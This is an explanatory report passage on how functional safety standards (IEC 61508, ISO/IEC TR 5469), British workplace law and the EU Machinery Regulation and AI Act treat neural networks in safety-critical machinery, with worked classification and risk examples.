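The York group's solution was to use a different kind of network. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2004), in *Exploiting Safety Constraints in Fuzzy Self-organising Maps for Safety Critical Applications*, worked with a network that represents what it has learned as fuzzy rules. An engine rule might be "if the temperature is high and the speed is high, set the fuel flow to 40". The rules are fuzzy because a temperature can be high to a degree, say 0.7, so several rules can apply partially at once. A typical fuzzy system takes a weighted average of what they recommend:

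y = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here each r is the output that a rule recommends, and each m, between 0 and 1, is how far that rule applies.

This makes some safety properties easy to prove. Suppose hazard analysis shows that the fuel flow must stay between 30 and 60. The designer can restrict every r to that range during training. A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest members, so y also stays between 30 and 60, however training changes the rules within their limits. If no rule applies, the formula divides zero by zero, so analysts also have to look for inputs that no rule covers.

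Development alternates between learning and safety analysis. Experts write down the rules they know, analysts examine them for hazards, and an algorithm turns them into a network. Training then adjusts the rules and adds new ones. The analysts extract the resulting rules, check them again and decide how far each may change. The network can then continue to learn in service within those limits.

Kurd and Kelly called the constrained network a "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), they tried it on a computer model of an aircraft engine and reported that it could adapt as the engine deteriorated and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. A simulation is better evidence that the method is feasible than that a real engine would be safe.

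The 2003 paper warned that constraints could remove too much of what made networks attractive. For example, allowing learning only during development simplifies the safety argument but prevents the network from adapting in service. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) maintained that the SCANN kept "valuable performance characteristics", including the ability to learn and generalise to new inputs.

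The larger drawback is probably that such a network can handle fewer kinds of problems. If each input is low, medium or high and every combination gets its own rule, four sensors need 81 rules and ten sensors need 59,049. A designer can leave out many combinations, but people still have to read and check the remaining rules. That is feasible for an engine with a few sensors, but it seems unlikely to work for a camera image, where no single pixel means anything to a safety analyst.

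Bounds can also become outdated. In *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009) pointed out that engineers usually derive bounds from safety analysis of known hazards, but the context in which the system operates can change. They proposed that the system manage risk while it runs.

### What later documents kept

The Aston approach has lasted better than York's insistence on looking inside the network. Adelard still want both process and product evidence, and they treat errors as random, which is close to the statistical view of 1997. York's demand for repeatable behaviour is rarely an issue for Adelard, because they mostly exclude networks that learn in service.

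Chambers and colleagues report that companies in HSE's 2024 survey said they checked their training and operational data. Some also had a third party review their systems, though this was sometimes another department of the same company. Companies most often reported difficulties with data quality and availability. Nabney and colleagues had noted 27 years earlier how few tests there were for weaknesses in data.

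Understanding a network's internal workings is now something to do if possible. Chambers and colleagues list interpretable models among the measures that companies use "where feasible". Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, wrote that proving networks acceptably safe for roles such as driving vehicles and controlling processes was considered impossible with the methods then available. They named the difficulty of showing how a network reaches its conclusions as one of the main obstacles.

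## How do functional safety standards treat a trained network?

The functional safety standards now in force contain almost nothing about trained networks. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its software part, IEC 61508-3, assumes that people write the program. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published technical report TR 5469, which classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety and by how far the existing standards apply to them. The requirements meant to build on it are unfinished, so a company that wants to put a network in a safety function today has to construct much of the safety argument itself.

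### What IEC 61508-3 requires of software

IEC 61508-3 covers all the software in a safety-related system, including firmware and operating systems, as well as the tools developers use to build it. IEC grades the standard's development techniques by systematic capability, a scale from 1 to 4 for how well a component's development protects against systematic failures. A safety function that needs SIL 3 normally needs software with a systematic capability of 3.

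Developers begin with a specification, which for the factory vehicle might include "stop if anything is within three metres or the scanner reports a fault". They trace this requirement forward to the design, the code and the tests, and trace each of those back to a requirement. A reviewer can then spot missing functions and code that meets no requirement. Coding rules keep the program readable, for instance by limiting interrupts, pointers and recursion. Reviewers inspect the code, and analysis tools examine it without running it.

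Tests must exercise the program's structure as well as its functions. The tables include four measures of structural coverage, each with a target of 100%: entry points, statements, branches, and the conditions within each decision. To cover the conditions, testers show that each one can change the decision's outcome by itself. For the stopping rule, this takes three tests. The vehicle must stop when an object is two metres away and the scanner is healthy, stop when there is no object and the scanner is faulty, and keep going when there is no object and the scanner is healthy.

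### The entry on artificial intelligence

In the 2010 edition, the table of techniques for software architecture lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to give the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

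The entry's scope is less clear. Nearby entries in the table include error-detecting codes, retry mechanisms, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, which help software handle faults while it runs. Read literally, the entry covers AI that corrects faults, which would exclude a network that detects people in camera images. Analog Devices treats the entry as guidance on AI in general, and a cautious assessor might do the same.

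The literal reading wouldn't help a developer much, because a camera network that stops a vehicle is still software in a safety-related system. The rest of the tables therefore apply, and they are much harder to satisfy than the AI entry.

The railway software standard has a similar entry, in a table whose scope has also needed clarifying. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* outlines a draft amendment explaining that the table is mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

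### Why the usual evidence loses force

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives five reasons why a trained network is harder to verify and validate than ordinary software.

Because training data replaces a detailed specification, developers can't trace individual aspects of a trained network's behaviour to specific written requirements.

Developers also can't separate the effects of different training data. In a conventional design, engineers give each hazard its own safeguard, try to keep the safeguards from interfering with one another, and test each one alone. Suppose a hazard analysis identifies crouching workers, and the developers add 5,000 images of them to the training data. Training adjusts weights that the network also uses to detect everyone else, so the network might now detect crouching workers but miss more people who are carrying boxes. The developers have to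 retest everything, and they can't attribute any particular reduction in risk to the new images.

Structural test coverage is nearly worthless for a trained network. A typical network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a test on a single photograph of an empty corridor could achieve 100% statement coverage without showing whether the network detects people. In ordinary code, the structure of the program partly matches the structure of the problem. For example, a program has a branch for scanner faults because somebody thought of that case, and a test that runs the branch tests the case. TR 5469 finds that most AI built from data lacks this correspondence.

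A trained network's outputs are also hard to predict, even though the calculation is usually deterministic. If ordinary code stops a vehicle for an object at 2.0 metres and at 2.5 metres, an engineer can read the comparison in the code and conclude that it will also stop at 2.2 metres. But if a network classifies two images correctly, the engineer can't conclude that it will correctly classify a third image that looks similar to both.

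Finally, drift can make old evidence misleading. A new sensor with a different bias voltage, or a change in lighting, can give the network inputs unlike those in training. The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, a network might judge how close an operator may come to a machine, and the factory might later run the machine faster. The three-metre limit in ordinary software would then be wrong too, but an engineer could find the number and change it. The network would need retraining, which brings back all the problems above. TR 5469 therefore recommends planning for updates from the earliest stages of design.

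### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 gives an example classification scheme with two scales. One, the usage level, describes where the AI is used and what it can do there.

| Usage level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | A camera network that stops a vehicle |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, where it cannot make automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses sensor faults |
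| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates part of the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps develop a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A steering network that makes the scanner intervene more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A route planner on an isolated computer |

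The definitions of B1 and B2 are terse and can be read in other ways. Level C also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction, as long as its failure wouldn't make the risk unacceptable. A maker of bin-lorry cameras would probably prefer this classification because it treats the camera as an extra. It is justified only if the risk would be acceptable without the camera. Otherwise, the camera performs a safety function and belongs at A1.

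The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the AI:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods fill the gap.

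One product can contain elements of different classes. The mathematical library that multiplies the weights can be class I, while a deep network that uses it is more likely to be class II or III. A trained model can also reach class I if engineers can analyse and verify what it has learned, which is realistic for a formula with two learned coefficients. York's network built from fuzzy rules was an attempt at something similar on a larger scale.

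The table below shows what TR 5469 prescribes for each combination.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply an "appropriate set of requirements" for that usage level | No adequate set of properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

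At every level except D, the AI may learn only during development. At level D it may continue learning in service.

For class II, the developer has to work out the appropriate requirements for each level by combining existing safety concepts with the literature that TR 5469 reviews. A network is class II only if adequate methods exist for its application, so a developer who assigns that class at the start of a safety case has assumed much of what the rest of the case needs to show. Two companies could correctly assign different classes to the same type of network if one needs to detect people in a bright, tidy hall and the other in a quarry at night.

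If a company can't find adequate methods for its network, the only option left in the class III column is level D. The company then has to isolate the network so thoroughly that its behavior can't affect safety.

### How developers derive acceptance criteria

For AI that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 divides the system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from that data and from human expertise (this stage includes training), and processing new inputs to generate outputs. The stages are meant to make developers consider the data as well as the program, not to serve as a project plan.

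For each stage, the developers choose desirable properties, break them down into topics, and find methods that address the topics. They use those methods to set acceptance criteria, which may include numerical limits. For one example, a network that interprets camera images in a car, TR 5469 assigns properties to the stages as follows.

| Property | Question | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | How can anyone specify what a pedestrian looks like? | Knowledge, output |
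| Interpretability | How can engineers gain insight into the design? | Output |
| Generalisation | Can the network interpolate across its range of inputs? | Output |
| Domain shift | Is it working within the domain of its training data? | Knowledge, output |
| Robustness | Can small disturbances change the output? | Data, output |
| Diversity | What makes two networks different enough to check each other? | All three |
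| Confidence | How should engineers treat the network's confidence levels? | Output |

One topic under specifiability is the labelling policy, which covers questions such as how annotators should treat partly hidden objects and how many people should label the same image. In the example, two annotators independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third person relabels a random 10% of the images. The measure is the distribution of labelling quality.

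A developer could turn this into a criterion such as "annotators disagree on fewer than 1% of boundary pixels". The example doesn't give such a limit, and one would be hard to defend. The criteria have to support an overall argument that the system meets a general standard of acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable or being at least as safe as the existing system. Nobody has a formula that converts 1% disagreement into dangerous failures per hour. The method produces an organised list of evidence, but the developer and the assessor still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

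### Which software techniques still apply

An annex to TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row. It often distinguishes elements that are the same in every application, such as the mathematical libraries, from those that depend on the application, mainly the model. The table below summarises the most important rows.

| Technique | Libraries and other general code | Trained model |
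|---|---|---|
| Typed languages, language subsets, coding rules | Apply | Very difficult to apply |
| Tracing requirements to the software | Applies as usual | Sometimes difficult, because the requirement is vague |
| Structural test coverage | Applies | Applies to the code that describes the model, but covering the possible inputs is hard |
| Limits on module size | Apply to lines of code | Limit the number of nodes, connections or layers instead |
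| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole application |
| Functional and probabilistic testing | Applies | Applies if the test data suits the task |

Conventional methods are worth applying to the general code because they can find faults that could make a good network miss people, such as a library that rounds numbers wrongly or a converter that swaps two colour channels. Developers often train a network with off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow, which is hard to certify. They can then use a separate, certified tool to convert the network into the program that runs on the machine. TR 5469 gives TensorRT as an example. Certifying the converter helps show that the installed program computes what the trained network would have computed, but not that the trained network was right.

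The annex states that many other techniques are also applicable to AI, which is probably too generous. Input partition testing, for example, divides the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tests a few members of each group. This is reasonable for "objects closer than three metres", because the code makes the same comparison for all of them. A tester can also define the group "people in orange jackets", but testing a network on ten of them provides little assurance about the eleventh. In contrast to the annex, the main text of TR 5469 warns that many existing test techniques may be inefficient or completely ineffective for AI built from data.

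### Three systems classified

**A network that stops a robot when it detects a person** is level A1, because the network is in the safety function and nobody confirms its decision. TR 5469 assigns the same level to a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. In that design, cameras send images to a network, which estimates the distance to every point in the scene. Conventional software converts the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything violates the safety limits, and stops the motor if so.

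The design is easier to specify than a network that answers "person" or "no person", because engineers can put a box at two metres, compare the network's estimate with a tape measure and state a permitted error. Standards for protective sensors already define detection through measurements with a stated tolerance, whatever the technology. The conventional software around the network can therefore be class I, and the network itself would be class II if the developers can find adequate methods for it. They still have to show that its training images match the warehouse, and that dirt on a lens or a shiny floor doesn't make it report a wrong distance with high confidence.

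**A network that diagnoses a sensor inside a safety system** is at level A2 if it can report a fault but doesn't control the safety function. How much the evidence matters varies a great deal within this level. Suppose the sensor has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and the machine stops safely whenever the network detects one. If the network detects 90% of these failures, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. If it detects only 60%, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band. Designers who use the 90% figure in their calculation therefore need good evidence for it. They need much less if the system meets its target with the network left out of the calculation. TR 5469 accordingly allows the assessment to depend on how critical the diagnosis is.

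**A network may optimise a process behind a conventional trip**, which is a protective function that shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. The optimiser isn't part of the trip, so the choice is between levels C and D. Level C is the safer assumption, because an optimiser can change how often the trip has to act. Suppose the trip has the same figures as the cut-off for the runaway speed controller, which allowed one accident in 500 years. If the optimiser saves energy by running closer to the pressure limit, and the process now needs the trip once a year instead of once in five years, the rate rises to one accident in 100 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

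To claim level D, the designers would have to show that the optimiser can't disable the trip or increase the demands the process places on it. Separate hardware meets the first requirement but isn't enough by itself. Fixed limits on the optimiser's commands may meet the second, if someone has derived them with the trip in mind. The column at Yokkaichi has both fixed rules and separate interlocks, so it might qualify.

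### Where the standards stood in late 2026

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026. Voting on that draft and on the draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

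The new edition adopts the three classes under the name "software technology class". According to the draft scope that IEC published for comment, Part 1 applies on its own to class I software, and in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. There is no route for class III software, although designers can still apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of the software part mentions all three classes in one garbled sentence, which developers could misread as permitting class III.

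A 2025 draft of the software part limits its treatment of AI to references to outside guidance, according to IEC's foreword, so the old entry on fault correction has presumably gone. The draft's annex on "data driven systems" appears, from its headings, to cover software that users configure with parameters and to have little to do with machine learning. The new requirements for development tools, which IEC lists among the main changes, may matter more for networks because training software is a development tool whose output goes directly into the product.

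TS 22440 is further behind. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, attributes it to a joint group from the international committees for AI and functional safety. DIN, the German standards body, lists the requirements part as for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. The project began as a single document, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records as deleted on 6 May 2024. ISO/IEC registered the requirements and guidance parts as new projects the same day. Comments on a committee draft of the examples part closed in April 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published.

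If the new IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 before TS 22440 does, it will refer developers of class II networks to requirements that haven't been published yet.

Machine builders more often use IEC 62061 or ISO 13849, and neither currently has a separate route for trained components. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), an amendment to IEC 62061, covers topics such as periodic testing and emergency-stop devices but doesn't appear to cover AI. IEC 62061 leaves the design of complex programmable subsystems to IEC 61508, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery functional safety of safety related control systems*. A builder designing a neural network for a camera under IEC 62061 will therefore probably have to turn to IEC 61508, and then to TS 22440.

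### The IET guidance

British engineers can also use the 2024 guidance from the IET, which the defence ministry's science laboratory funded. It organises the evidence under ten "pillars of assurance": hazard analysis, specification and architecture, data, machine learning, verification and validation, security, algorithmic behaviour, human factors, maintenance and operation, and legal and ethical questions. The IET wants developers to consider the pillars together, because a decision under one often affects another. For instance, retraining a network to fix a data problem changes its behaviour and may invalidate earlier tests.

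Under the guidance, developers who use unconventional techniques must still justify the result against the principles of the existing standards. The IET recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. It also warns that AI makes the whole system more complex, and that developers need to control versions of the data, algorithms and any third-party code, as well as the hardware and ordinary software.

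The pillars are useful for checking that no subject has been missed, and they go beyond TR 5469 by covering the people who operate and maintain the system. They don't specify how much evidence an assessor needs. The IET cautions that there is no consensus yet on good practice, and that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

### Does it matter that TR 5469 sets no requirements?

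One objection to relying on TR 5469 is that nobody has to follow it. The certification company Nemko explains, in a publication also titled *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, that a technical report offers information and good practice rather than mandatory requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't conform to it as it can to IEC 61508. A manufacturer could also choose a convenient usage level, declare the network class II, list some methods and claim to have followed international guidance.

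Parts of the TR 5469 scheme lead to documents that contain requirements. Class I elements and everything at level D are covered by the existing standards. The new edition of IEC 61508 will use the classes to define its own scope, so they will affect what a manufacturer can claim under that standard. An assessor who has to judge an argument from first principles can use TR 5469 to ask why a network is at level C rather than A1, or which methods justify class II. A company that can't answer has a weak case.

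This reply is fairly convincing for the optimiser behind a trip, where most of the evidence concerns conventional equipment. It is much less convincing for a class II network at level A1, such as the one that stops a robot. Firm requirements matter most for that combination, but until TS 22440 is finished, the manufacturer and its assessor have to agree on them case by case.

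## What do workplace and machinery law require?

Companies have to keep people safe even if no suitable standard exists. British workplace law sets this as a general goal and leaves the method to whoever creates the risk. The goal covers every neural network but gives companies little idea of how much evidence is enough. EU machinery law is more specific about what manufacturers must document and which products need an outside examination, but nobody has settled whether its strictest rules apply to an ordinary trained network.

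### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Most of the law that HSE enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, so it applies whatever the technology, as HSE explains in its statement on AI. A company whose use of AI affects safety at work has to assess the risk and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable".

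The Court of Appeal explained this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A company weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble a precaution would take, and may leave the precaution out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a bin lorry has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of fatally crushing someone, and an extra safeguard would cut this to 1 in 20,000. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the safeguard is worth £900 a year, or £9,000 over ten years. If the safeguard costs £5,000, the company should fit it. At £20,000 it probably still should, because a cost of about twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. At £500,000 it could reasonably refuse.

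If the safeguard is a camera with a neural network, the hardest figure to justify is the 1 in 20,000, because it depends on how often the network misses people. For familiar hazards, companies can mostly avoid this kind of calculation by following recognised good practice. HSE want AI risk to reach the same point, where it is no longer novel and companies manage it like any other risk. They expect this to happen "as benchmarks develop", so for now many companies have to make the argument themselves.

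The burden of proof makes this harder. Once the prosecutor has shown that the company exposed people to a risk, section 40 of the Act requires the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A company that replaced a laser scanner with a camera-based neural network would have to explain why it didn't keep the scanner as well. Good test results for the network would help, but they wouldn't show that keeping the scanner was not reasonably practicable.

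Section 6 also requires those who design, make, import or supply equipment for work to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, to arrange any necessary testing, and to provide information about the use for which they designed and tested it. A company that has bought a camera system can therefore ask the supplier what it was tested on, and a supplier that cannot answer may itself be in breach of section 6.

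Even if there has been no accident, section 20 lets inspectors enter a workplace, take photographs and measurements, question people, and demand any documents they need for their investigation. For a learned component, they could ask for the risk assessment, the supplier's test report, maintenance records and evidence that staff know what the system cannot detect. An employer with five or more employees must keep the main findings of its risk assessment in writing. An ordinary factory doesn't need a formal safety case or HSE's approval before it switches a network on, so the first outside examination of its evidence may come after somebody has been hurt.

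### HSE's plans for AI

HSE regulate the use of AI in the workplaces they cover. As a market surveillance authority, they also enforce the law on the design, manufacture and supply of machinery for work. After an accident, they could therefore investigate both the factory that relied on a camera and the company that sold it.

In the version of its statement dated 31 December 2025, HSE promised only to continue developing an approach. In the newer version, it commits to publishing guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. The guidance could be very useful if it describes the evidence HSE expects for particular uses, rather than only repeating that companies must assess their risks.

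HSE have reviewed machinery standards for ways to support the safe adoption of robotics and AI, and have studied AI in process safety with support from the AI Security Institute. The ThinkSHARP project is studying how handing mental work over to AI affects human performance in major hazard industries. This is directly relevant to the operators at Yokkaichi, who have become comfortable leaving the valves alone. HSE also plan to work with industry on crop sprayers that use AI to pick out their targets.

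HSE will also consult on changing the regulations for reporting workplace accidents. Adding a question about learned components to the reporting form would begin to fill the gap in accident data, though HSE don't mention one.

The rules for selling machinery in Great Britain are separate from the 1974 Act. The UK government intends to update the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 with measures similar to the EU's, and to keep recognising the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. In Northern Ireland the EU rules apply directly. British manufacturers and buyers therefore have good reason to follow changes to the EU rules.

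### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its preamble cites a 2020 Commission report that found gaps in how EU product safety law deals with AI and robotics. The Regulation covers machines that companies sell and those they build for their own use. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, meet a long list of health and safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

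For most machines, the manufacturer does all of this without an outside examination. An annex lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the job. Products in Part B need one unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. (These are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised as a way of meeting the law.)

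Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body examines only the built-in system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). Part B includes protective devices that detect people, whatever technology they use.

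The European Union requires the technical file to contain the risk assessment, drawings, test results and a list of the standards applied. If sensor data controls the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation behind it. This is the Regulation's closest equivalent to a requirement for evidence about training, and it applies whether or not the network keeps learning. However, it requires only a description and sets no minimum standard for the data or testing. A manufacturer could accurately describe a test on 200 images, and the notified body or the authorities would have to decide whether that was enough.

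The manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years, and national authorities can demand the source code or "programming logic" of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as unambiguous and understandable to humans, which doesn't describe a million weights very well. An authority that asks for source code might therefore receive the program without the weights, though it could argue that the weights are programming logic, a term the Regulation doesn't define.

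The Regulation requires two logs. Every machine's control system must allow a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, which stays available for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. An investigator could use the second log to find out what a network reported just before a collision, but the Regulation reserves both logs for proving compliance to a national authority. An employer who wants to use them to study near misses should probably write that use into the purchase contract.

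A machine may learn in service, but only within the limits that the manufacturer sets for each safety function in the risk assessment. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.

The Regulation also defines the "substantial modification" that turns an employer into a manufacturer. It is a change that the original manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that calls for further protection, such as a guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. Converting a manual forklift to drive itself with a neural network would very likely qualify. Adding a camera that can only stop the forklift creates no hazard, so it probably would not qualify unless the employer also removed another safeguard.

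### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen network, whose weights stay fixed after training, belongs in Part A.

The certification company Intertek prefers a broad reading. It argues in *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* (2025) that a network with fixed weights may count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek acknowledges that most machine-learning systems stop learning once deployed, so the broad reading would bring many more products into Part A. Intertek also sells AI assessment services, which the article promotes.

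On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it can change after the product leaves the factory. The wording supports this fairly well. Part A already specifies "machine learning approaches", so "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if it covered every trained network. The European Union also requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, a requirement that makes little sense for a network whose weights never change.

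The purpose of Part A favours the broad reading. The criteria for adding a category to it include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and both apply to a frozen camera network. The narrow reading would also leave Part A covering very few products. But a court would have to start from the wording, which seems to fit the narrow reading better.

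The table shows when a manufacturer would need a notified body. It assumes that the vehicle is not itself on the list.

| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera network that detects people, sold separately as a safety component | Yes, unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Yes |
| The same network, built by a vehicle maker into its own vehicle | Probably not | Yes, for the network only |
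| Network that performs a safety function and keeps learning in service | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen steering network with no safety function | No | No |

The dispute currently makes little difference to who assesses the separately sold camera. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Regulation. The maker therefore can't use the Part B exemption and needs a notified body on either reading.

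The dispute matters much more for built-in networks. One maker of driverless factory vehicles might buy its camera from a specialist while another trains its own network. On the narrow reading, a notified body examines the specialist's camera, but nobody outside the second company has to examine its network, even though that company may have far less experience than the specialist. The second company could probably also omit the one-year record of safety decisions.

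The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and one of its drafting groups is working on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The draft on AI safety functions was not among them because the editors had not fully agreed on it. The Commission confirmed in the minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that the guide won't be binding.

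According to the same minutes, certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but a product that has to meet new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate covering them. A manufacturer with a frozen network and a delivery date in late January has to decide now which interpretation to follow. Going to a notified body is legally safer, but it takes money and time that a competitor might not spend.

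### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU also has a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, which puts its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two conditions that make AI in products high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require third-party assessment of the product.

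Annex I of the Act lists these laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, in addition to each product's own law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, and the requirements have to come through each product's own law. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July, and it came into force three days later. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law that the Commission writes and that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The act must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human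 oversight, accuracy and robustness. It must also reflect the duties to run a quality system, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

These new machinery requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties for products that remain in Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment, begin on the same date. Manufacturers can keep selling a Section A model already on the market by then without meeting the new duties, as long as they don't significantly change its design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a network counts as a significant change.

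The Omnibus also clarified the term "safety component". A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Helping users or improving performance is not enough. But the definition still also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the Omnibus but discuss both parts of the definition, give the example of AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

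Under the guidelines, AI that detects wear in safety-related parts also performs a safety function. The network that warns a technician about worn brakes would qualify, even though a functional safety engineer would probably treat it as a maintenance tool. A company can't avoid the definition just by giving its product a modest label. If a maker calls its bin-lorry camera an aid to crew behaviour but claims in a sales brochure that the camera prevents crushing, the brochure counts as evidence of the camera's purpose.

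The argument over "self-evolving" also affects which networks count as high-risk, because AI in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires third-party assessment. If a frozen, built-in network falls outside Part A, it probably isn't high-risk either, and the Commission's new requirements wouldn't apply to it. Under that reading, the undefined term could exempt a large share of industrial networks from both assessment by a notified body and the AI rules.

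### One assessment or a gap?

The move to Section B simplifies the procedure for manufacturers. EUROGIP explains that a company should no longer have to assess its AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Two assessments could mean two sets of documents, and possibly two interpretations of the same risk, without making anyone safer.

The duplication may not have been as bad as this suggests. The AI Act already allowed companies to combine its risk management with their work under product law. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had agreed that a suitably competent machinery body could also check the AI requirements without becoming a full notified body under the AI Act.

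The machinery amendment came at short notice and remained in dispute for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. Parliament passed the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

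The main objection is that the move could leave a gap in oversight. EUROGIP cautions that the effect depends on a delegated act that the Commission has yet to adopt. If the delegated act is weak, machinery will have weaker AI rules than lifts. If it is late, the AI Act won't fill the gap, because machinery has already left Section A. The Machinery Regulation's requirements would still apply, but they are less detailed on training data than the AI Act's.

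The gap for employers is more definite. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. This article no longer applies to machinery, and the European Union left it off the list of duties that the delegated act must reflect. The Machinery Regulation covers the design and supply of machines and leaves member states to protect the people who use them. EU employers' duties therefore come from national laws under two older directives, 89/391/EEC on risk assessment and 2009/104/EC on work equipment. These duties are general, much like the British ones, and do not mention neural networks.

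The critics seem to be right about employers, because a network that worked well in the manufacturer's tests can still fail in a factory with different lighting. The Commission hasn't yet produced the delegated act, so it's too early to compare it with the AI Act and judge the rest of their case.

### What each company must be able to produce

| | Great Britain | European Union, from 20 January 2027 |
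|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, at sale | Technical file and declaration of conformity; information on safe use and on what the product was designed and tested for | Technical file, with a description of data, development and testing where sensor data controls safety; declaration of conformity; notified body's certificate for Part A, and for Part B without full harmonised standards |
| Manufacturer, after sale | Updated information if a serious risk comes to light | Technical file for ten years; source code or programming logic if an authority needs it; a machine able to keep the five-year software log and, if self-evolving, the one-year decision log; AI documents under the delegated act, by 2 August 2028 |
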